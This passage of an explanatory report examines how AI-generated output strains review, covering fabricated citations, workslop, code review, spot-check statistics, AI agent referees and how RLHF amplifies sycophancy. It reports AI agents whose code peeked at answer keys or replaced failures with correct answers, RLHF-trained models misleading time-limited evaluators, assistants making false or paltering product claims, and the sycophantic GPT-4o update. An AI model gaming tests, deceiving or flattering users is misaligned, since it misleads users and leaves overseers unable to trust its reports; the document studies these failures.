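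By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued through December, these collections would have gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few fabricated references among many real ones. The rate was higher in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and among authors with fewer earlier publications. Those authors had also increased their output faster than comparable authors.

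Another large study, by Topaz and colleagues in the Lancet, found far fewer fabricated references. They identified one in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues examined had about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27% implies one fabricated reference for every seven papers. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 40. This may be partly because Topaz and colleagues counted individual references they identified as fabricated, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total from the rise in failed searches.

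Small errors in method can greatly change estimates of fabricated references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were suspect. After a recheck using the papers' source files, the corrected version put the fabrication rate at about 0.14%.

According to both large studies, fabricated references have become much more common, and reviewers' taste in prose cannot explain the increase. It shows that some authors do not check what AI gives them. Most references are still real, however, and a paper with a false reference can have sound results.

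### Where the additional papers end up

The best evidence against a general decline is *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* by Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025, revised October 2026). They followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025 and counted only peer-reviewed articles. They classified researchers as AI users if words typical of AI became more common in their titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and matched them with similar researchers whose writing had not changed in this way.

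AI users published 19% more than matched non-users in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. With other definitions of AI use, the 2025 figure ranges from 52% to 88%. The gains were larger for early-career researchers and for people in countries whose languages are very different from English. This method does not date AI use by the first flagged paper, but it can identify AI users only from what they publish. Productive people may also have taken up AI sooner, so the true effect could be smaller.

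The average prestige of the journals they published in rose by about 1%, although this result varied with the method. Filimonovic and colleagues measured prestige with a citation-based ranking and used each journal's 2019 score throughout, so a change in a journal's reputation could not affect the result.

Each author's best placement of the year improved by 5% and the worst declined by 3%. Some of this widening is automatic, because an author with more papers will tend to have both a better best placement and a worse worst one. After adjusting for the number of papers, only the improvement at the top remained, so the additional papers do not seem to have harmed the authors' best work.

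Journal prestige is a limited measure of quality. It covers only papers that a journal accepted, not the rejected ones that editors and reviewers also had to read. Good journals also publish only so many articles, so AI users could place more papers in them by displacing other authors, without research as a whole improving. And peer review misses errors it should be able to catch. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

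These results are compatible with the journal's experience. Heavy AI use is associated with weak submissions, most of which a selective journal rejects, but many researchers use AI to finish more papers of roughly their usual standard and publish them somewhere. The average submission may have become worse even if the average published paper has not. Editors in other fields have not seen a uniform decline either. In the panel discussion *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), one journal editor had seen more incoherent papers but could not tell whether AI was responsible. Another said careful authors were using AI to present their work better, which made their papers harder to reject at first reading.

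### What workslop costs

Office documents rarely get an independent review, so most of the evidence on them comes from surveys. Niederhoffer and colleagues conducted the best-known survey in August and September 2025 for BetterUp, a coaching company, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They asked 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States about workslop, describing it without using the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025).

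Of these workers, 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case. From these times and the workers' salaries, the researchers estimated a cost of $186 per month. They estimated that a company with 10,000 employees would lose more than $9 million a year (Fortune, 2025).

The $186 monthly cost seems to apply only to people who received workslop. If all 10,000 employees lost that much, the annual cost would be 10,000 × $186 × 12 = $22.3 million. If only 40% of them did, it would be $8.9 million, close to the published figure, and the average across all employees would be about $74 a month.

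The calculation also counts all the time spent on each case, including time people would have spent on a good document. BetterUp says the average case took 1 hour and 51 minutes, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. Counting only the extra time, which is 18% of the total, reduces the cost to about $33 a month for each affected worker, or $1.6 million a year for the company.

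Even this figure leaves out the time the sender saved. If AI saved the sender more than 20 minutes, the company saved time overall in a case with one recipient. But the figure also excludes the harm from any unnoticed errors, which could be much larger than the cost of the lost time.

The survey's answers are also hard to reconcile. At two hours per case and $48 an hour, $186 a month covers about two cases. But respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder. Two cases would be 15.4% of only 13 items, and most desk workers receive far more than 13 emails and documents in a month. Respondents probably had different things in mind when they answered the two questions.

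These figures depend on people's memories and on their guesses about whether a colleague used AI. The survey doesn't compare AI-generated work with poor work from before AI or by people who don't use it, and offices produced plenty of slide decks with little content before 2022. BetterUp also has an interest in the result, since it presents the survey alongside a pitch for its coaching platform. The survey is good evidence that many workers have received AI-generated work that annoyed them and took up their time, but it cannot show that documents have become worse on average or that performance targets were responsible.

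In a 2025 survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne asked people about their own use of AI, so respondents didn't have to guess about their colleagues' use. Of those who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it. People seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so these admissions are more convincing than complaints about colleagues. But the percentages don't show how serious the mistakes were, or how many the same people would have made without AI.

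### Why trials find better work

Controlled trials usually find that AI improves office work. In 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and experienced professionals rated their work 18% higher. That year, Dell'Acqua and colleagues also studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 40% higher. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who didn't.

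Current models are much more capable, and newer trials, such as Han and Yi's experiment with different pay schemes, also find benefits. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the wider literature and found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller in studies of ordinary workplaces where researchers had not assigned the AI. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that some of the gains on simple tasks may come from people pasting in the AI's answer unchanged.

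These trials are consistent with the evidence of weak submissions and workslop. In a trial, everyone does the same task, which researchers chose because it is worth doing and can be graded. Outside a trial, people use the time they save to do work they would otherwise have skipped, and some of it is weaker. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 papers with an average quality of 60 out of 100. AI raises that average to 63 but also brings in 40 more papers averaging 45. The overall average falls to about 58, even though the papers that would have been written anyway are better on average.

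The graders also only have to score a press release, whereas an office worker who receives a market analysis has to base a decision on it and may find only then that a key figure is missing. Ratings are most reliable when the task has a correct answer, and the consultants' results show that AI can raise ratings on one task and lower accuracy on another.

The incentives also differ, because Han and Yi scored participants' work for quality and required even those on fixed pay to meet a minimum standard. An employee who gets credit for each document has less reason to improve it.

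Finally, most trials time only the person doing the task. Suppose AI saves someone an hour writing a report, but each reader needs 20 extra minutes to make sense of it, as the respondents in BetterUp's survey estimated. With one reader, the company gains 40 minutes. With three it breaks even, and with ten it loses 2 hours and 20 minutes. A trial that timed only the writer would record a one-hour gain in every case.

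## Can checking keep up with the volume?

Readers have limited time for the extra minutes they spend on each document. If output grows *k* times and reviewing time stays fixed, each item gets 1/*k* of its previous attention. If reviewing time grows *h* times, each item gets *h*/*k*, which was about half at the company with the doubling target. The same arithmetic applies to raters who judge a model's answers against a timer.

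Missed errors can grow much faster than output. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the errors in a batch of reports, and each minute of reading is equally likely to turn up any error that remains. If output grows *k* times but reading time stays the same, the share of errors missed becomes 0.1^(1/*k*). When a batch with 100 errors doubles to one with 200, the reviewer misses 63 errors (32%) instead of 10 (10%). But the reviewer also catches 137 errors instead of 90, and so looks more productive when judged by the number of errors found.

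The reviewer could instead read half of the reports properly and skip the rest. This catches more errors than skimming everything only if the reviewer can pick a half that contains more than 76% of the errors.

### What a partial check proves

Reviewers often check a few claims in a document and take the rest on trust. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much confidence such a check justifies. In their model, a reviewer picks *b* of a document's *n* claims at random and checks them without error. The document passes if none of the checked claims is false.

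Suppose half of all documents are clean and the other half contain two false claims each. A flawed document passes if the reviewer happens to leave both false claims unchecked, which has probability

*q* = (*n* − *b*)(*n* − *b* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

With 20 claims and five checks, a flawed document has a 55% chance of passing (*q*). If 500 of 1,000 documents are flawed, about 276 of those pass, along with all 500 clean ones. A document that passes therefore has a 64% chance of being clean (500/776). With 100 claims and the same five checks, *q* rises to 90%, about 451 flawed documents pass, and the chance that a passing document is clean falls to 53%. That is only about three percentage points higher than before the reviewer checked anything.

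The overall pass rate rises from 78% to 95%, so a manager who tracked it might think the documents had improved. A careless author also gains from padding, because adding 80 true claims to a document with 18 true and two false ones raises its chance of passing from 55% to 90%.

The table shows how likely a document is to be clean after it passes, for different numbers of checks.

| Claims checked | 20-claim document | 40-claim document | 100-claim document |
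|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 57% | 53% |
| 10 | 81% | 64% | 55% |
| 20 | 100% | 80% | 61% |
| 50 | – | – | 80% |

A reviewer has to check about half of a document's claims to be 80% sure of it, however long it is. A reviewer who used to check 10 claims in each 20-claim document could be 81% sure of the documents that passed. If the number of documents doubles and the reviewer checks only five claims in each, that drops to 64%. If the documents also double in length, it drops to 57%.

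Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. If a reader gains *V* by accepting a clean document and loses *L* by accepting a flawed one, they should accept a document only when the chance that it is clean is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). If *L* is 1.5 times *V*, this threshold is 60%, so the reader should accept the 20-claim document and reject the 100-claim one, although both passed five checks.

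Spot checks work worst when errors are rare. If half of all 100-claim documents were clean and the rest had ten false claims each, a document that passed five random checks would have a 63% chance of being clean. If the rest had only two false claims each, the chance would be 53%. As AI makes fewer errors per document, readers therefore learn less from a pass, although more documents are clean to begin with. If 90% were clean and the rest still had two errors each, passing five checks would raise a reader's confidence only from 90% to 91%.

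Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on artificial documents assembled from two collections of claims, each claim labeled by whether evidence supported it. When a simulated reviewer checked five claims in documents that each contained two false ones, the share of these documents that passed rose from 22% at 10 claims to 88% at 80 claims, as the formula predicts. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how well people check, because the simulated reviewer chose claims at random and never made a mistake.

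Real reviewers miss some errors, and they don't have to choose claims at random. One who recognises a false claim only 70% of the time could be 60% sure of the 20-claim document, instead of 64%. But a reviewer who knows where errors tend to be can do much better than one who checks at random. If the errors in a 100-claim document are always among its ten statistics, checking five of those ten gives 82% confidence instead of 53%, which is more than checking fifty claims at random would give.

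### Reviewers under load

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who had reviewed code before AI-assisted writing became common, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. The table shows how often they encountered particular problems compared with before.

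| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The PR was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last row goes the other way, probably because AI writes descriptions that busy authors used to skip. Most respondents (56%) also felt more mentally drained by review than before, while 24% disagreed.

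Some interviewees linked the pressure to counts of output. One mentioned a need "to merge 3 PRs a week", and Newman and colleagues report that such numbers may count for more in performance reviews. Another said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

This kind of survey can show how common an experience is at one company, but not how many faults tired reviewers missed. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those struggling most may have been the most likely to reply. The interviewees also had unusually heavy review loads, and some of their complaints, such as authors ignoring comments, had become less common among the developers surveyed.

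For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review, labelled them with a language model and then worked out by hand which causes the writers described. In these accounts, people with a heavy load read less closely and become less willing to review. Polished code makes this worse, and one writer complained that "seniors are rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Reviewers who read shallowly also understand the code less well, so their later reviews get worse.

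Accounts like these can suggest how the damage might happen, but not how often it does. Vocal early adopters and companies with tools to sell write a large share of them, and AI may have written some. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer their theory as claims for others to test.

Their own data from GitHub partly contradict this pessimism. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged PRs written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for PRs written by people. But they also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent PRs and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more PRs now get a review but each review is less thorough.

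Who does the reviewing also matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent PRs, compared with 21.5% for human PRs. Agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

### Relying on the AI's comments

Many reviewers now start from an AI's comments. Rosalia Tufano and colleagues tested this practice with 29 professional developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). The developers reviewed some code unaided and some starting from a review by ChatGPT. They accepted 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it had flagged. With ChatGPT's review, the number of trivial problems they found rose, but the number of serious ones did not. They saved no time because they had to check the comments.

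Having a person check only what an AI flags removes most of the benefit of a second reader. Suppose the AI and the person each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If the person checks only what the AI flagged, at least 20% get past both.

Automated comments do not always reduce the human workload. In a company study by Umut Cihan and colleagues, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), the number of human comments per PR did not fall significantly after the company introduced an AI reviewer, and PRs took longer to close. Developers may have spent the extra time fixing problems the AI had found, which would be a benefit.

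These two studies used older models, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, still treats such findings as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much. In Newman and colleagues' survey, which is more recent than the two studies, 78% of developers who used AI for review said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet AI users were no less likely than non-users to struggle with the volume, and reported slightly more difficulty. People with heavy loads may have been quicker to adopt AI, so this does not show that it failed to help.

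However, 46% worried at least half the time that they hadn't reviewed the code well enough themselves after relying on AI, and 54% said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time. Newman and colleagues count over-reliance among the four most severe problems with AI review, and it is the only one of the four for which developers offered no helpful remedy.

### Where AI can do the checking

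The obvious way to check a growing volume of AI output is to have AI do it. If output grows by a factor of *k* and people have no more time for checking, AI has to check a share 1 − 1/*k* of the items so that people can give each remaining item as much attention as before. That share is half if output doubles and 90% if it grows tenfold.

Checking can keep up with the volume when a computer can determine whether the work is right. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and in searches for better programs, a computer can verify a candidate with negligible effort, often as soon as an AI produces it. Researchers can then generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work, so a high volume of bad output does little harm.

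A computer-checked proof guarantees only the statement that was checked. Bichler and Gopal, for example, published a Lean version of selected algebraic steps in their model of academic journals. Lean can confirm that those steps follow from the assumptions, but not that real authors and reviewers behave as the model assumes.

Automatic tests have a similar limit, because they catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI fix that solved the original problem but would have broken how most people viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it.

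AI can also catch errors in experiments. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that check one another's work while running physics experiments on diamond. Their first experiment agreed with the theory, and a hurried researcher might have stopped there. But repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had been drifting, so the agents treated the result as inconclusive. They changed the procedure without loosening the criteria for success, and the new experiment supported the theory. This one successful demonstration does not show how often such agents would miss a problem.

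### Sixteen flawed drafts

The broadest test of AI reviewers so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 35 laboratories ran 936 AI agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. Most of the studies were experiments on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

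The agents were good at checking numbers. They kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported figures to the output files they came from. When they recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This rules out invented or miscopied figures in those claims, but a faulty experiment can still produce figures that match its files.

Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Of the 21 drafts they flagged, 11 (52%) were flawed, compared with the 50% expected from picking drafts at random.

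The corrected drafts disclosed the limitation, but the referees still objected to it. The journal's editor, also an AI agent, concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". This is a serious failing, because an honest author gets the same verdict as a misleading one. However, the referees did locate the weakness in most of the flawed drafts, and 16 pairs are too few to give a precise error rate.

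Reading the code revealed more. While the referees were offline, the editor examined the code behind three submissions and found within 15 minutes that it didn't support the claims in any of them. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found that answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

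A guest editor also turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The scripts overturned the headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. Rejecting the conclusion after every major criticism and keeping it after every minor one would have been wrong in 103 of the 276 cases (37%).

The agents were weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. Limits on computer access caused thousands of errors, which some agents plotted as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. More reviewers of the same kind might not have helped, because many of the agents ran on the same models and shared blind spots.

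Other evidence suggests that automated review helps but misses serious problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which only 10 of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers still found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

### Does checking scale worse than writing?

Ma argues that checking falls behind the volume of papers, and that better AI alone will not solve the problem. A better text generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, but somebody still has to apply a better checker to each paper, and a long scientific argument is hard to divide among several checkers. Prose makes checking harder because authors leave assumptions unstated and scatter their evidence, so every reader has to reconstruct the argument before testing it. Dishonest or careless authors can also keep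 using unreliable models, however good the best ones become.

The point about applying a checker to each paper is weaker than it seems, because an AI also has to generate each paper. Both costs grow in proportion to the number of papers, so the important figures are the costs of generating and checking a single paper. The agents' journal obtained 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. A journal could easily afford that for every submission, but cheap reviews of the text are unreliable. Running the code or using better models could reduce that problem.

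One check can serve many readers. Once a computer has checked a proof in Lean, other readers can rely on the result or rerun the check with little effort. Everyone who reads a paper can likewise use an audit that traces its numbers to its files. Such checks also work on papers by careless authors, because a journal can run the code without knowing which model wrote it.

Ma's argument is stronger for work that can't be checked by running it. Ma cites a report in Nature that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. If AI writes both the paper and the review without going back to the evidence for either, more reviewing adds little assurance.

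Some checks also depend on the physical world. In biomedicine, as Zitnik explains, each test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. Generating hypotheses faster then mostly lengthens the queue for the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, even though the company develops such systems.

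Bichler and Gopal expect AI to take on more of the technical checking, but they want people who are accountable to their field to decide whether a sound result is significant. They don't assume that people judge significance more accurately than AI. In a pilot they cite, reviewers' scores were more consistent for a paper's quality than for its impact. An AI would be harder to test on impact, because the experts it would have to match disagree more with each other.

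## Do human ratings train models to please rather than to be right?

RLHF trains a model on people's choices between answers, and a rater without time to check the facts may choose the more agreeable or better-written answer. Training on those choices could produce a model that pleases people without being right more often.

### From comparisons to a new model

Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to imitate examples of good answers. RLHF usually comes next and has three steps.

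1. **Comparisons.** Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one.
2. **Reward model.** Developers train a second model to give each answer a score, called a reward, that predicts the raters' choices. In the standard version, the chance that answer A beats answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), where *r* is the reward. If raters choose A 60% of the time, its reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's.
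3. **Optimisation.** The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those the raters saw.

The third step aims for the highest value of

average reward − *β* × average of ln(new probability / starting probability)

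where *β* (beta) is the price of drifting. At the best balance, an answer's reward minus *β* × ln(new probability / starting probability) must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving some probability from one answer to another would raise the total. Rearranging gives the new model, often called the tilted policy:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / *β*) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this result. A low *β* means strong optimisation, because the penalty for drifting is small.

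### How a slight lean among raters grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to explain how training can make a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, so that answer's reward is 0.41 higher than the correction's. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 if *β* is 1, and by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, if *β* is 0.1.

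| *β* | Agreement after training, if it starts at 20% | If it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 2.2% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 37% |

A 60–40 preference among raters can therefore produce a model that agrees with the false belief 94% of the time. Shapira and colleagues note that training has little to amplify if a model almost never agrees with false beliefs. That is true when optimisation is weak, but in the bottom row even a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time ends up agreeing 37% of the time.

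The same reasoning covers any trait that some answers have and others lack. Let *g* be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(*g*, exp(reward / *β*)) / *Z*

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. When optimisation is gentle, this is close to Cov(*g*, reward) / *β*. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait have higher rewards on average than answers without it, so a trait can grow because it tends to accompany what raters like, even if no rater wanted it. In the example, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.41, or about 0.065. This predicts a rise of 6.5 percentage points at *β* = 1, close to the actual 7.3.

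Accuracy increases in the same way when raters reward it. If they chose a correct answer over an incorrect one 60% of the time, the table would show how correct answers spread. The result depends on which answer raters favour when the agreeable one is false.

An answer can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than the alternatives. Suppose raters compare one answer that agrees with the user against ten equally common corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear that they prefer it 99% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average difference in reward between it and the corrections is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09. Gentle optimisation would therefore make corrections more common. Strong optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so in other cases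 a few very appealing agreeing answers could outweigh many decent corrections.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. They instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

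They then had a model answer each prompt several times without those instructions and kept the answer with the highest reward. As the number of attempts grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the theory, but it also means that on most of these prompts the rewards pushed the model towards the truth.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty, *λ* (lambda), from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

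*λ* = *β* × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

or zero if this is negative. Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(reward / *β*) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the same average among its corrections. With one answer of each kind, the penalty is simply the difference in reward. Subtracting 0.41 from the agreeing answer in the first example would keep agreement at 20% for every *β*.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers. To use the correction, developers would need to detect agreement reliably during training and know which of the users' beliefs are false. It also doesn't remove sycophancy already present in the starting model, so if that model agreed with false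 beliefs 80% of the time, the corrected one could too.

### Raters on a timer

Raters can have throughput targets too. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a September 2025 Guardian investigation for which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate answers from Google's AI products. One rater had 30 minutes per task when she started. About six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each, and she began to doubt the quality of her work.

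Managers first told another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later, she says, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Raters also said they had to judge answers on subjects they did not know, such as astrophysics. When two raters disagreed, they met to settle on a score, and one worker said the more domineering of the two usually won.

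A small loss of checking time could matter a great deal because optimisation magnifies small biases in the ratings. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a more pleasing wrong one. Raters who find the error always choose the correct answer, and those who miss it choose the wrong one 70% of the time. If raters find the error in half of all cases, the correct answer wins 65% of comparisons. If they have half as long to check and so find the error in only 25% of cases, the correct answer wins 47.5% of comparisons, and the reward favours the wrong one.

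With *β* at 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time, training on the slower ratings would make the model right 99.8% of the time, compared with 27% for the faster ones. These numbers are invented, and the tighter deadline falls just past the point where the majority switches to the wrong answer. With a higher detection rate, raters could lose half their time and still favour the correct answer. But the calculation shows that ratings that look only slightly worse could give a developer a very different model.

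Google told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many data points that help it measure its systems, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Android Authority quotes an almost identical earlier explanation from Google. If Google does not train on these ratings, the calculation above does not apply to them directly. Biased ratings could still affect the product if developers use them to decide which version of a model to release, because choosing the highest-rated version also optimises for ratings, though much more weakly than training does.

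The raters did not know how Google used their work. Ten people from a workforce that once included almost 2,000 specialist raters are too few to show how common these deadlines were. Nobody in the investigation compared the accuracy of ratings made in 15 minutes with that of ratings made in 30.

### Higher approval without better answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people with little time can tell when this kind of training has improved a model. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. People judged 250 outputs from before RLHF and 250 from after it. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned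 more for correct judgements.

In all three versions of the experiment, people approved the trained model's work more often although it was barely more accurate.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
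| Questions, with a reward model trained on ratings made without a time limit | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second version, people's judgements of the trained model's output were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were trying just as hard as before the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's false arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

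Training the models on true correctness made them more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not the optimisation method.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of rushing raters. The time limits applied to the people who judged the finished models. One of the rewards came from raters who had as long as they wanted, and training on it still made wrong answers more convincing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than anyone can read carefully in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's own argument and might have resisted it if they'd had more time.

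In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues studied an AI assistant that helps a shopper choose between products. The shopper can see only the prices and has no way to check what the assistant says about other features. The researchers used models trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, and varied what the assistant knew about a feature the shopper wanted.

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Said the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
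|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product did not have it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate how likely it thought each statement was to be true. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between those estimates and what the model told the user. An index near 1 means the model's claims had little to do with its estimates. An index near 0 means the claims closely followed the estimates or consistently contradicted them, as a liar's would. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, so the false claims cannot be due only to the model becoming worse at judging what was true.

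More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Paltering, or misleading people with literally true statements, rose by 57.8%, and unverified claims rose by 55.6%. Paltering also harmed shoppers' decisions more than before.

The shopping task is close to a worst case, because a pleasing falsehood doesn't hurt the shopper until they buy the product, which happens after they give the rating. On two wider sets of prompts, the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues tracked increased by only about 4% to 10%. An AI judge did the labelling and matched the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time, but the human judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. The counts of false claims about products are stronger evidence than the counts of paltering, since they depend less on a judge's taste.

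### The GPT-4o update

The best-known commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

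A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models with a combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

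User approval also carried too much weight in the decision to release the model. OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call".

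The same people wrote the prompts and rated the answers here. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes ratings favor sycophancy more, because a user with a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater might not. They have not tested this, and the GPT-4o episode cannot confirm it, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs signal.

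The episode is still strong evidence that user approval can be a poor guide to quality in a commercial product. It also complicates the case against human ratings, because OpenAI says another part of the reward had been restraining sycophancy. The ratings did harm when they gained weight relative to other signals.

### Sycophancy before the preference stage

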